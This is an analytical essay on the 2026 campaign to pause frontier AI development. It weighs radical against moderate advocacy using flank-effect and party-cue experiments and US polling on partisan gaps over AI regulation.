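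Some of the signs of change that Elmore found in 2026 are weaker than they look. The White House used export controls to shut off access to Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, which she calls a "partial pause". The order shows that a government can act against a leading AI company overnight, but it restricted access to a finished model, not the training of new ones, and Elmore offers no sign that campaigners played any part in it. She also cites David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who used to say "We've got to let the private sector cook". He later shared an article, with the comment "Yes", arguing that AI development should stop immediately if any of the companies' dire warnings are true. Someone who thinks the warnings are false could agree with that and still oppose all AI regulation.

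Anthropic's change of language is harder to dismiss. In June 2026 the company said the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has pressed for a global halt since it changed strategy in 2024, saw this as an opportunity, and its *Announcing* (2026) told supporters that this was an excellent time to ask their representatives for an international halt. Anthropic was asking only for the option to pause, and Amodei still opposes a general halt.

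It is also unclear whether campaigners influenced Anthropic. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the company's report that month warned that AI systems might design and train their own successors within two years. Anthropic could have reached this technical concern without any protests. It also had commercial reasons to think about its image, since the same article says it had reportedly filed only days earlier to sell shares to the public at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. The campaigners may have contributed a familiar word for an idea that events had made attractive, which would be a real contribution but a smaller one than Elmore has in mind.

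Campaigners also disagree about how far outside the accepted range they should go. PauseAI has cut its ties with PauseAI US, the separate organisation that Elmore started, and said one reason was that PauseAI does not attack people's character. In the discussion under *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, one defender of Elmore said that her harsh judgments of people at AI companies make it easier for others to speak more strongly. Another participant asked for evidence, since abrasive moral condemnation did not seem to have achieved much for animals. The reply was a personal observation that people don't think certain thoughts until they have seen someone else express them.

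### A simple demand brings in people

Da Rui and Fournes argue that a movement cannot rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options". "Align AI" takes a long explanation, and "regulate AI" could mean almost anything, but most people think they understand "pause AI" at once. They may understand it differently, since supporters have in mind anything from a six-month delay to an indefinite worldwide halt, but the slogan can still attract people who would disagree about the details.

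PauseAI wants volunteers because it thinks legislators have already heard the arguments but lack a reason to act on them. At the group's Brussels conference in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the campaigners but asked for more public support. Da Rui and Fournes also want the movement in place before an accident or other shock makes politicians willing to act, because by then it may be too late to start one.

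PauseAI's results so far are small, but it has also had little money. It had spent less than $600,000 in three years and had groups in more than 15 countries. In *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, an attendee at the group's conference described local organisers who canvassed at festivals and kept going back to their representatives, and came away with a more favourable view of the group. The Wall Street Journal and MIT Technology Review covered the London march in February 2026. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, PauseAI and Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's existing harms, were there in equal numbers. If about 300 people marched, perhaps 150 of them came for the pause.

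Signatures are easier to collect, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted over 50,000 for the superintelligence statement. But the largest grassroots opposition to AI companies formed around data centres. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that over 800 community groups in 49 US states are organising against them, and that the number of groups more than doubled in the first three months of 2026. The groups object to the effects on water and electricity bills, and to profits going to distant shareholders. People seem more willing to organise against a particular building near their homes than against a technology, however simple the slogan.

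PauseAI's biggest success with British politicians came from a moderate request. Sixty of them signed an open letter from its UK chapter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, complaining that the company had broken voluntary commitments on testing. Volunteers drawn in by the demand for a pause had worked on a request that an ordinary policy group might have made, and the group's call for a pause did not stop these politicians from signing. This is only one letter, but it supports da Rui and Fournes's claim that a constituency built around a pause can help any serious safety policy.

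### Moderation buys little

Advocates who have lost patience with modest proposals usually mention the veto of California's SB 1047. They reason that if companies will resist annual safety reports as fiercely as a ban, advocates may as well ask for the ban. Leticia García Martínez, who briefs British politicians for the nonprofit ControlAI, makes a related point about resources in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. The article cites a count of 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024, before there was any pause bill in Congress. Most of these companies lobby on many subjects besides AI, so the figure shows how many lobbyists they could assign to AI, not how many work on it.

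Moderation may still help even if the companies fight a reporting bill as hard as a ban. Suppose they spend $10 million against either one, but the reporting bill has a 30% chance of passing and the ban has a 1% chance. Leicht says that the easiest rules, on transparency, reporting and whistleblowers, are "going pretty well".

Nate Soares of MIRI advised the drafters of SB 1047 to be much more explicit about extinction. A friend of his who had helped write the bill, which was vetoed, thought a slightly weaker version might have passed. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares points out that Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance talked about AI regulation as a gift to China or to established companies. He thinks they had not understood it as a response to a threat to everyone's lives, and that a request for annual reports gave them no reason to, because it would seem "fishy" for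 people who really expected to die to ask for paperwork. Soares admits that the veto fitted both his and his friend's existing views, so it could not settle their disagreement.

Moderates may also learn more from their work. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research describes trying to persuade AI companies to adopt fairly cheap safety measures. His listeners know the subject and notice when he bluffs, so he has to keep learning. Because he asks for specific things, he can also see whether anyone does them. Someone who campaigns for a complete change of course mostly addresses people who know little about AI, and may find it hard to tell a real ally from a politician who only sounds like one. When asked whether this persuasion had worked, one person said that companies including Google DeepMind were researching Redwood's methods and planning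 to adopt them to some extent.

Shlegeris acknowledges that these advantages don't prove moderates are right about strategy, and his critics think they have drawbacks. One commenter replied that the friendlier you are with people, the harder it becomes to see their work as harmful, which is also how regulators come to serve the industries they oversee. Another compared the moderate to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Small technical questions get quick, informed answers, but how to change the governance of AI may matter more. These objections are fair, and Shlegeris has shown only that moderates hear more from companies. Legislators are a different audience, and Bricmont's example suggests that some of them already agree and are waiting for voters to demand action.

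### People who want a pause should say so

Leahy and Gabe's main complaint is about honesty. They had met many people who thought AI progress should ideally stop but considered this infeasible, so they campaigned for something milder while avoiding outright lies. Leahy and Gabe still call this lying, defining a lie to include "hiding your beliefs, in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things". They also think it harms those who openly call for a halt. When Leahy and Gabe did so, people told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed, and companies used the apparent disagreement against them. If everyone who privately wanted a halt said so, each of them would look less eccentric.

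Readers made two good objections. The first is that someone who would like a minimum wage of $20 can campaign for $15 because it has a better chance, and this is dishonest only if they deny wanting $20. The second is that many of the people who stay silent may not believe that AI progress should stop. If everybody assumes they do, people who honestly disagree start to look as if they are hiding their real view.

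Advocates have some evidence that frankness works with politicians. Soares recalls a dinner where the boldest thing other guests would tell an elected official was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he feared superintelligence would wipe everybody out, perhaps starting within three years. When Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky sought endorsements for their blunt book on the subject, they approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly and a sixth gave a qualified statement. But most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private would do so in public. Convincing politicians was not enough, as PauseAI had also found in Brussels.

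ControlAI has the largest record. Staff and MPs who saw its draft statement warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026 more than 100 British parliamentarians had signed. In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, Gabriel Alfour, who devised the campaign, concludes that fear of the Overton window had been groundless. A critic in the comments counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the 112 names Alfour cited. The rest sat in the House of Lords or the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The critic also looked up five of the MPs, found that only one had spoken about superintelligence, and noted that another motion critical of AI had attracted 33 MPs. Signing commits a politician to little, but the prediction that nobody would sign was wrong.

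The statement asked for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" and did not mention a pause. ControlAI raised the case for prohibiting superintelligence later, once members knew the subject. Its success is therefore evidence that campaigners can be frank about the danger, but weaker evidence about the effect of opening with a demand to stop. The campaign did lead some members to go further than the statement. In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence, one specifically about an international moratorium.

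García Martínez also found that a politician's party made little difference to how a meeting went, and that a background in computer science or a child working in technology often mattered more. She advises against changing the message to suit a party, because people compare notes and the advocate loses their trust. British parties have not taken opposing sides on AI as they would in a partisan backlash, so her meetings can't show what would happen in Washington. ControlAI has been trying the same approach there since mid-2025 and has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff on the need for a worldwide prohibition.

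Candour could also protect moderate rules from the charge that they are a pretext for a halt. Opponents cannot expose a hidden aim if an advocate has already said, "I would prefer a pause, and I think this bill is worth passing anyway". An advocate can say this when asked in a senator's office, without organising a public campaign for a pause.

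## Experiments on radical demands and party signals

Leicht expects a pause campaign to hurt the prospects of moderate rules, while the campaigners expect it to make those rules look reasonable. Researchers have tested similar predictions on other issues in randomised experiments, varying what people read about a movement or which politician they see backing a policy.

### Destructive methods helped moderates, radical demands hardly mattered

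It is hard to tell from studies of real movements whether radicals cause moderates' success or react to it. A group may turn to sabotage, for example, because a moderate rival is already winning. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments in the United States that avoid this problem.

The first experiment had 1,116 participants, recruited in equal numbers from Republicans, Democrats and independents. They read about two animal rights groups. The description of the first group's demands and methods varied between participants. The group wanted either better conditions on factory farms and less meat-eating, or an end to all human use of animals. It either held marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic, poured blood and entrails over streets and delivery trucks, and sometimes advocated violence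 against farmers. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group, which held peaceful demonstrations against cruelty, and said how much they supported this second group.

The second experiment, with 1,656 people, did the same for climate change. The first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. It either marched peacefully or damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The one-year demand is the closest of these to an AI pause, because its supporters want a quick stop while others in the movement want gradual change.

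| What the first group was like | Support for the moderate animal group (1 to 7) | Support for the moderate climate group (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate demand, peaceful | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical demand, peaceful | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Moderate demand, destructive | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical demand, destructive | 5.17 | 72.8 |

The radical group's destructive methods raised average support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 in the first experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the second. Both gains are small, about 0.14 standard deviations. Participants saw the moderates as less extreme by comparison and identified with them more. The radical demand had no statistically significant effect on support in either experiment. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public trusts actions more than mission statements, which groups write partly to make themselves look good.

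PauseAI and its allies mostly combine a radical demand with lawful methods, so the second row of the table resembles them most closely. The moderate climate group scored 1.75 points higher in that row than in the first. If the four groups of participants were about the same size, the 95% confidence interval for that difference is roughly -2 to +5.5 points. The experiment is therefore not good evidence that a radical demand helps moderates. It is also evidence against the idea that such a demand seriously harms them, at least when no politician is associated with it.

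The radical demand did reduce support for the group that made it. In the animal rights experiment, support for the first group averaged 4.46 when its aims were moderate and 2.53 when it wanted to end all use of animals. Its destructive methods reduced support by about half as much. PauseAI could likewise be unpopular without making an organisation that wants audits less popular.

Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly to the radical group. Simpson and colleagues had thought Republicans might ignore the differences between activists, or use the radicals as a reason to condemn the moderates, but they found no sign of either. Republicans liked the moderate groups less than Democrats did, and the radical group didn't change that.

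These figures all measure support for an organisation, whereas the backfire argument is about support for rules. The researchers also asked about climate policies and, in the animal experiment, about intentions such as eating less meat. Destructive methods made no difference to the answers. Simpson and colleagues take this as reassurance that radicals didn't harm the wider cause. But the extra goodwill towards the moderate group also didn't turn into extra support for policy, which is what pause campaigners need from a radical flank.

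Later experiments suggest that the gain for moderates depends on the audience. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) gave people invented newspaper articles about two protest groups. In Britain, 485 people read about a dispute over vegetarian catering at a university. When the second group harassed people and injured a security guard, support for the peaceful group rose from 3.36 to 4.12 on a seven-point scale, or half a standard deviation. In the United States, 455 people read about a campaign against fracking in Utah. When the second group rioted and vandalised the mayor's house, support for the peaceful group rose from 3.56 to 3.83, a difference that could easily be chance. Support did rise among people who already cared about the environment, but not among those who didn't. If the same is true of AI, a radical flank would increase support for moderate rules mostly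 among people who already worry about AI, and would have little effect on the sceptical senators whose votes a bill still needs.

The American experiment also offers some support for Lermen's complaint that moderates make radicals look extreme. Support for the violent group averaged 2.70 when the other group was also violent and 1.91 when the other group was peaceful. But the British experiment found no clear effect, and in both experiments the radical group was radical in its methods rather than its demands. The same was true of Just Stop Oil. A survey taken before and after its motorway blockade found more support for a moderate climate group afterward.

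### Extreme protest costs a movement support

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) tested how extreme protest affects support for the movement that uses it. It defines extreme protest as protest that people see as harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both. The six experiments covered movements including animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Trump, and had 3,399 participants in total, according to *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support* (Dolan, 2020). In every experiment, people supported a movement less if it used tactics such as blocking highways or vandalising property. In five of the six, they also supported its central cause less. Participants saw the actions as immoral and stopped identifying with the people who took them.

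Sympathisers reacted this way too. The Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Willer teaches, reports that conservatives became less supportive of anti-abortion activists who blocked the entrance to a clinic, and liberals less supportive of anti-Trump protesters who held up his supporters' cars. Feinberg told Dolan that extreme protests against Trump made people more willing to support Trump. Activists don't seem to expect this. In a pilot survey of 121 activists, all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics, and they thought such tactics would win the public over.

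These findings mostly fit with those of the flank experiments, which Willer and Feinberg also helped to run. A group that throws stones loses support for itself, while a peaceful group working on the same issue may gain some. The findings on policy are harder to reconcile, since extreme protest usually reduced support for the cause in these experiments but did not change it in the flank experiments. Perhaps reading about a peaceful group straight afterwards reminded people that they could favour climate policy without favouring vandalism. If so, having well-known moderates gives a movement some protection against its own extremists, but neither set of experiments tested this.

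For AI, the results are mainly a reason to be careful about tactics. Marching through London and writing to members of Congress are not extreme protest on this definition. But Dolan lists inflammatory rhetoric among the behaviours that lost movements support, so a campaigner can lose support without breaking any law. PauseAI's insistence on not attacking people's character therefore looks sensible. The remarks about bombing data centres that Levin hears quoted in Washington may do harm for the same reason, whatever policy they were meant to support.

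### Party leaders repel the other side

Leicht's argument depends on a politician's involvement, but none of the groups in the flank experiments had a politician attached. Stephen Nicholson's *Polarizing Cues* (American Journal of Political Science, 2014) tested how much a politician's name matters by asking people about immigration reform and housing foreclosures during the 2008 presidential election. Some read only a description of the policy, some also read that Barack Obama supported it, and some that John McCain did. Both claims were true, because the candidates had taken the same position.

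Obama's name made Republicans more likely to oppose the policy, and McCain's did the same to Democrats. Neither candidate increased support within his own party. Democrats who heard that Obama backed a policy supported it no more than Democrats who heard no endorsement. In the full article, also called *Polarizing Cues*, Nicholson found the same pattern with President George W. Bush, whose endorsement put off Democrats without persuading Republicans. He also compared politicians with party labels and found that only the politicians polarised people.

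If the same holds for AI, making Sanders the main spokesman for a pause would reduce support among Republicans without raising it among Democrats, and Bannon would have the reverse effect. Campaigners who list both men as supporters hope that each will reassure his own side, but Nicholson's results suggest that each might do more to put off the other side. Nicholson didn't test joint endorsements by opposed politicians, though, and a Republican who sees Bannon's name next to Sanders's may well conclude that a pause isn't just a left-wing idea. The results may also apply less to Sanders and Bannon than to Obama and McCain, who were their parties' nominees at the height of a campaign. Sanders has never been a nominee, and Bannon is a broadcaster whom many voters may not recognize.

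Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, found that a leader can shift opinion within his own party. Because Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions, they could use real statements of each kind. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, self-described conservatives and people who knew little about politics were the most likely to follow him in either direction. Barber and Pope conclude that group loyalty influences opinion more than ideological principle does.

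This finding conflicts with Nicholson's on whether leaders persuade their own voters. Trump may simply have more influence over Republicans than McCain had. Another experiment suggests that surprise also matters. People listened to speeches for and against immigration by both Obama and Trump, and the speaker's identity added to the effect of the words only when a leader told his own party something it didn't expect.

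Barber and Pope's result implies that Trump's opposition to a pause influences Republican voters more than Sanders's support does. This complicates the case against the campaigners, because Republicans who turn against a pause or testing may be following Trump, who opposed AI regulation before Sanders had introduced any bill. The result also suggests that the damage could be undone quickly, since a president who can lead conservatives to a liberal position could probably lead them to support mandatory audits.

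### Arguments still work, and some issues resist party signals

People can still be persuaded by arguments that their party's leader opposes. In *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) gave Americans 48 messages containing arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues. Some participants also learned that their own party's leader, Trump or Biden, took the opposite view. The messages persuaded them about as well as they persuaded participants who weren't told this. According to Rand in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, people treated the leader's position and the argument as separate pieces of evidence and took account of both.

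Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of Republicans favour mandatory safety testing, that hearing of Trump's opposition lowers this by 8 points and that a good argument for testing raises it by 4. On Rand's account, support among Republicans who hear both would be 56%. The argument adds 4 points whether or not they hear Trump's position, but testing is still less popular than if he had said nothing. Advocates who say that Republicans remain open to persuasion and critics who say that a party label loses votes can therefore both be right. The experiment also gave arguments an advantage they lack in real politics, because participants were told the leader's position without the justifications that friendly media would normally supply.

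Party signals can also have no effect when the parties agree. In September 2023, researchers showed 3,335 Democrats and Republicans a warning about the threat from China and attributed it to the Biden administration, the Trump administration or nonpartisan experts. The warning raised support for tougher policies in both parties whoever it came from, with no sign of a backlash when it came from the other party's administration. A 2019 experiment had suggested that hearing about China from the Trump administration pushed the parties apart. The 2023 researchers think the results differ because both parties had come to see China as a threat by then, so hearing the warning from an opponent gave people no reason to doubt it.

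The effect of a party signal seems to depend heavily on how far apart the parties already are. In two experiments, on immigration and energy, Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) found that people are more inclined to reason their way to their own party's position when politicians are polarised, meaning that the parties are far apart and each is united. By this definition AI was not yet a polarised issue in 2026. Democrats had not united behind a pause, and Hawley was working with a Democrat on AI legislation. Sanders's association with a pause should do less damage while that lasts than it would after the parties had taken fixed and opposite positions.

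Votes in Congress could change this, because voters learn from them where their party stands. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* cites an experiment in which Hill and Huber (2019) told people how each party had voted on a bill, and people then moved their views closer to those of their party's politicians. A lopsided vote on a pause bill might therefore teach Republican voters that their party opposes pauses, even if they had never heard of the sponsor.

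The experiments on party signals measured support only for the policy that the politician had endorsed, not for a milder measure on the same issue. Simpson and colleagues measured whether a reaction to one part of a movement carries over to another part, but their experiments didn't involve a politician. Leicht's prediction requires both a party signal and a carry-over to milder measures, and neither kind of experiment tested the two together.

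### What happens when people hear a politician on AI

The largest of these experiments was about AI itself. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, conducted in October and early November 2024. Some respondents read nothing, and the others read a statement by a fictitious politician who was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about AI and automation. The pessimistic politician warned of fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers.

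Among participants who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Support for specific measures moved less predictably. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for constraints on big technology companies, such as stronger AI regulation or breaking up the companies. The effects didn't differ significantly between left-wing and right-wing participants or between countries.

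The researchers also invited people to sign a petition on Change.org. The pessimistic statement left people about as willing to sign as before, while the optimistic and balanced ones reduced willingness by about 3 points. The researchers say that politicising AI reduced polarisation, but by polarisation they mean how many people chose the optimistic and pessimistic petitions compared with the balanced one, not the gap between Republicans and Democrats. Their headline finding is therefore weaker evidence against partisan backfire than it sounds.

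Still, the result is mildly encouraging for people who want to campaign on AI's dangers. A gloomy message from a politician increased demand for government action and didn't divide left and right. But the politician had no party, and the survey ran well before Sanders or Bannon became associated with stopping AI. The same paper mentions another experiment, in which Anelli and others (2025) showed workers videos of language models doing the main task of their own jobs. The videos affected support for AI regulation and for a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. This experiment also tested a worry about jobs. Party may already shape how people hear such messages. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians which found that beliefs about AI's economic effects line up with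 political preferences.

### From a survey answer to a vote

The effects of a single message fade. About two months after the AI survey, the researchers resurveyed 2,991 participants and no longer found any difference between those who had read a statement and those who hadn't. Trump had won an election in the meantime, and a real campaign repeats its message, so its influence might last longer. But someone who sees one headline about a pause bill probably won't be thinking about it when the next audit bill comes up.

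People's stated intentions are a poor guide to their behavior. Almost 43% of participants said they would sign one of the AI petitions, but about 3% did. Most experiments on flanks and party signals measure only what people say they would do. A legislator deciding whether a vote for testing is politically safe cares more about the few constituents who will call, donate or vote in a primary, and they may react quite differently from the average participant.

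Invented groups are useful in experiments because participants have no prior opinion of them, but for the same reason these experiments probably understate how easily a real campaign acquires a party label. A participant who reads about "Climate Action Today" knows only what the researchers wrote, while a Republican who reads about Sanders already knows that he is a democratic socialist.

Simpson and colleagues warn that their design favoured the moderates, because people read about the two groups one after the other and could easily see the contrast. With more time in between, they might have remembered only that activists in this field are extreme. The design also had no organised opponent, which may matter most. The researchers say opponents could try to persuade the public that the two groups are the same, and this could weaken or even reverse the benefit to the moderates. An AI company's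 lobbyist would have a clear reason to try this when arguing against an audit bill. The moderates might strengthen the contrast by responding with public disagreement with the radicals.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments showed people a demand to pause AI and then measured support for moderate AI rules among each party's supporters, though such an experiment would not be especially difficult to run.

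Researchers would recruit equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats and randomly assign each person one of six short articles. One would be neutral news about AI. In two others, an unfamiliar campaign group would ask for either mandatory safety testing or a pause. Sanders would make the same two requests in another two, and Bannon would ask for a pause in the last. Everyone would then read the same description of a bill on testing, audits and whistleblower protection, sponsored by one unnamed senator from each party. Participants would say whether they supported the bill and could message their own senators about it, which would show whether they cared enough to act.

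| Comparison of support for the testing bill | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Campaign group's pause and neutral news | Whether the demand does harm compared with no campaign |
| Campaign group's pause and its request for testing | Whether the same effort would do more good behind a moderate request |
| Sanders's pause and Sanders's request for testing | The effect of the demand when the sponsor stays the same |
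| Sanders's pause and the campaign group's pause | The effect of Sanders's name |
| Sanders's pause and Bannon's pause | Whether the choice of sponsor changes which party turns away |

The comparison between Sanders's two requests matters most for Leicht's argument. If Republicans dislike the testing bill equally after either request, the cause is Sanders himself, and he would also put them off by campaigning for testing. If only the pause request puts them off, the cause is the demand for a pause. Republican support might also rise after the pause article, which would be the positive flank effect that campaigners hope for.

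To simulate opposition, the researchers could show a random half of the participants an industry advertisement that calls the testing bill a first step towards shutting AI down. A pause demand might do no harm by itself but a lot of harm once opponents use it against the bill. Surveying all the participants again a month later would show whether any effects lasted.

The experiment would have to be large. If 70% of Republicans support the bill after reading neutral news, researchers would need about 1,400 Republicans reading each article, or 8,400 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 65% at the usual 5% significance level. They would need as many Democrats. Detecting a three-point fall would take about 3,800 Republicans per article. Showing that the party gap had widened by five points takes about twice as many people as showing that Republican support fell by five. Many bills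 pass or fail on small margins, so a finding of "no effect" in a study of 1,000 people would be weak evidence that the effect is too small to matter. The AI survey in three countries had more than 11,000 participants, so the simpler comparisons are feasible.

Many participants would already have heard of Sanders's bills, so even a very large experiment would measure only the effect of reminding them. If they already see AI regulation as partisan, the reminder could make no difference even if the original demand did great damage. Researchers could partly check this by asking participants at the start what they had heard about a pause and separately analyzing those who had heard nothing, though that group would also be the least interested in politics.

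Researchers could also run a shorter version with state legislators, who write many AI bills and are numerous enough for a modest experiment if they agree to answer. But the legislators would be reacting to a bill described in a survey, without the pressure they might face from lobbyists or primary challengers.

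## Polls: how far Republicans and Democrats differ, 2023 to 2026

In polls, most Americans support pausing AI development. YouGov asked about the open letter's proposed six-month pause in April 2023, days after the letter appeared, and found 69% in support, including 41% who supported it strongly, and 13% opposed. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports a survey of 1,509 adults from the summer of 2025, in which 67% supported and 16% opposed pausing work on systems that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place. That pause is close to the conditional ban that the superintelligence statement proposed a few months later.

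So the public had not turned against a pause two years after campaigners began asking for one. But total support can hold steady while the parties move apart. If the parties are the same size, a ten-point rise among Democrats and a ten-point fall among Republicans cancel out. The 69% and 67% figures are for the whole public, so the evidence for any party gap has to come from questions on related subjects, such as how fast AI is moving, whether the government regulates it enough, data centres, and Trump's record.

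### The gaps, question by question

The most useful polls repeat a question in the same words. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of mostly the same people in February and March and again in June and July. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares answers from 2024 and 2026. YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of AI in early May, three weeks later, and in late July.

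Other pollsters provide one reading each. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and a Fox News poll, reported in Balara's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), both asked about regulation in the spring. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) gives the September results from AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) dates from the same month. *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, gives results by party for a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters that ended on 5 October. *Trump and AI* (2026) is a single page of results from 1,007 likely voters in mid-September. It names neither a pollster nor a sponsor, so it deserves less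 trust than the others.

In the table, a plus sign means that more Democrats than Republicans gave the answer.

| Subject | Answer | Poll | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | AI is moving too fast | YouGov, 9–11 May 2026 | 77 | 68 | +9 |
| Pace | AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, 29 May–1 June 2026 | 71 | 66 | +5 |
| Pace | AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, 25–27 July 2026 | 68 | 56 | +12 |
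| Pace | AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, from Labow, September 2026 | 76 | 54 | +22 |
| Danger | AI's risks are very serious | YouGov, September 2026 | 53 | 29 | +24 |
| Rules | Government has done too little | Annenberg Public Policy Center, Feb–March 2026 | 77 | 53 | +24 |
| Rules | Government has done too little | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80 | 58 | +22 |
| Rules | Government is not doing enough | Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | 88 | 59 | +29 |
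| Rules | Regulation should be stricter | Reuters/Ipsos, from 蕃新聞, October 2026 | 80 | 61 | +19 |
| Rules | Protect the public before innovation | Fox News, from Balara, May 2026 | 83 | 77 | +6 |
| Rules | Safety before innovation | *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 80 | 73 | +7 |
| Data centres | Oppose new ones locally | Annenberg Public Policy Center, Feb–March 2026 | 57 | 39 | +18 |
| Data centres | Oppose new ones locally | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 69 | 54 | +15 |
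| Data centres | Limit construction | Reuters/Ipsos, from 蕃新聞, October 2026 | 69 | 43 | +26 |
| Trust | Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | Pew Research Center, 2024 | 54 | 70 | −16 |
| Trust | Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 74 | 61 | +13 |
| Trust | Approve of Trump's handling of AI | *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 4 | 40 | −36 |

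On every question about the pace of AI or the need for rules, most Republicans gave the same answer as most Democrats. The parties differ by just 6 or 7 points when respondents only rank safety against innovation. The gap is usually much wider when the question mentions the government, and widest when it mentions the president.

### Did the gap on AI's pace double in two months?

In July, 68% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 12 points. In September, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that it was developing too fast, a gap of 22 points. Whether these two polls alone are evidence that the parties were separating fast depends partly on how much of the 10-point increase could be sampling error.

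The 95% margin of error on a share *p* among *n* people is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), multiplied by an allowance for weighting. YouGov interviewed 1,559 people and weighted them so that about 31% were Democrats and 33% Republicans, which suggests roughly 483 Democrats and 514 Republicans. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 2.5 points, but YouGov states 3.3, so the allowance for weighting is about 1.33. The margin for Democrats is therefore 1.33 × 1.96 × √(0.68 × 0.32/483), or 5.5 points.

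AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 people in September, with a stated margin of 2.9 points, so its allowance is about 1.37. In its July poll, AP-NORC (2026) counted 530 Democrats and 379 Republicans among 1,165 adults. The same proportions in September would mean about 974 Democrats and 696 Republicans.

The margin of error on the gap between two shares is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. The same formula, applied to the margins on two gaps, gives the margin on the change between them.

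| | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, July | 68 ± 5.5 | 56 ± 5.7 | 12 ± 7.9 |
| AP-NORC, September | 76 ± 3.7 | 54 ± 5.1 | 22 ± 6.3 |
| Change | +8 ± 6.6 | −2 ± 7.6 | +10 ± 10.1 |

Each gap between the parties is probably real, but the gap could have widened by anywhere from 0 to 20 points. Democrats becoming more worried accounts for eight of the ten points of measured widening, while Republicans' views hardly changed. If those shifts were all that happened, the widening would not count as backfire.

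The two pollsters did not offer the same choices. The three answers that AP-NORC reports add up to 99%, so almost everybody picked one. YouGov's July answers add up to only 89%, which leaves about one person in nine unsure. YouGov's own polls suggest that this difference affects the results. In early May, its three answers added up to 100%, and 71% of people said that AI was moving too fast. Three weeks later, the answers added up to 88%, and 65% said "too fast". Public opinion probably didn't shift by six points in three weeks. More likely, some people who would have said "too fast" said they didn't know when they had that option.

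The poll most like AP-NORC's is therefore YouGov's from early May, and comparing those two gives the opposite result. Democrats go from 77% to 76% and Republicans from 68% to 54%, so nearly all the widening comes from Republicans. The two later YouGov polls, which seem to have offered the same choices as each other, also suggest this. Between the start of June and the end of July, the share saying "too quickly" fell by 3 points among Democrats and by 10 among Republicans. The margin of error on the Republican fall is about 8 points, so the fall may be real, although the largest of several changes will often look large by chance. The gap between the parties grew from 5 points to 12, but that 7-point change is well within its margin of error of about 11.

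The pollsters' methods also differ in ways we can't adjust for. YouGov samples from a panel of volunteers, whereas AP-NORC recruits its panel at random. In July AP-NORC counted independents who lean towards a party as members of it, while YouGov reports independents separately. AP-NORC found 8% who thought AI was moving too slowly, against 1% or 2% in every YouGov poll, which suggests that the samples or the wording differ in some further way. AP-NORC's interviews also took place in late September, after a burst of warnings from people inside AI companies, which Trump rejected. We can't measure how those weeks affected each party by comparing two pollsters who asked different questions. That would have required one pollster to ask the same question before and after.

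These polls therefore don't establish whether Republicans are becoming less worried about the speed of AI. Even if they are, that wouldn't mean they had turned against moderate rules, since someone can think AI is moving at the right pace and still want companies to test it.

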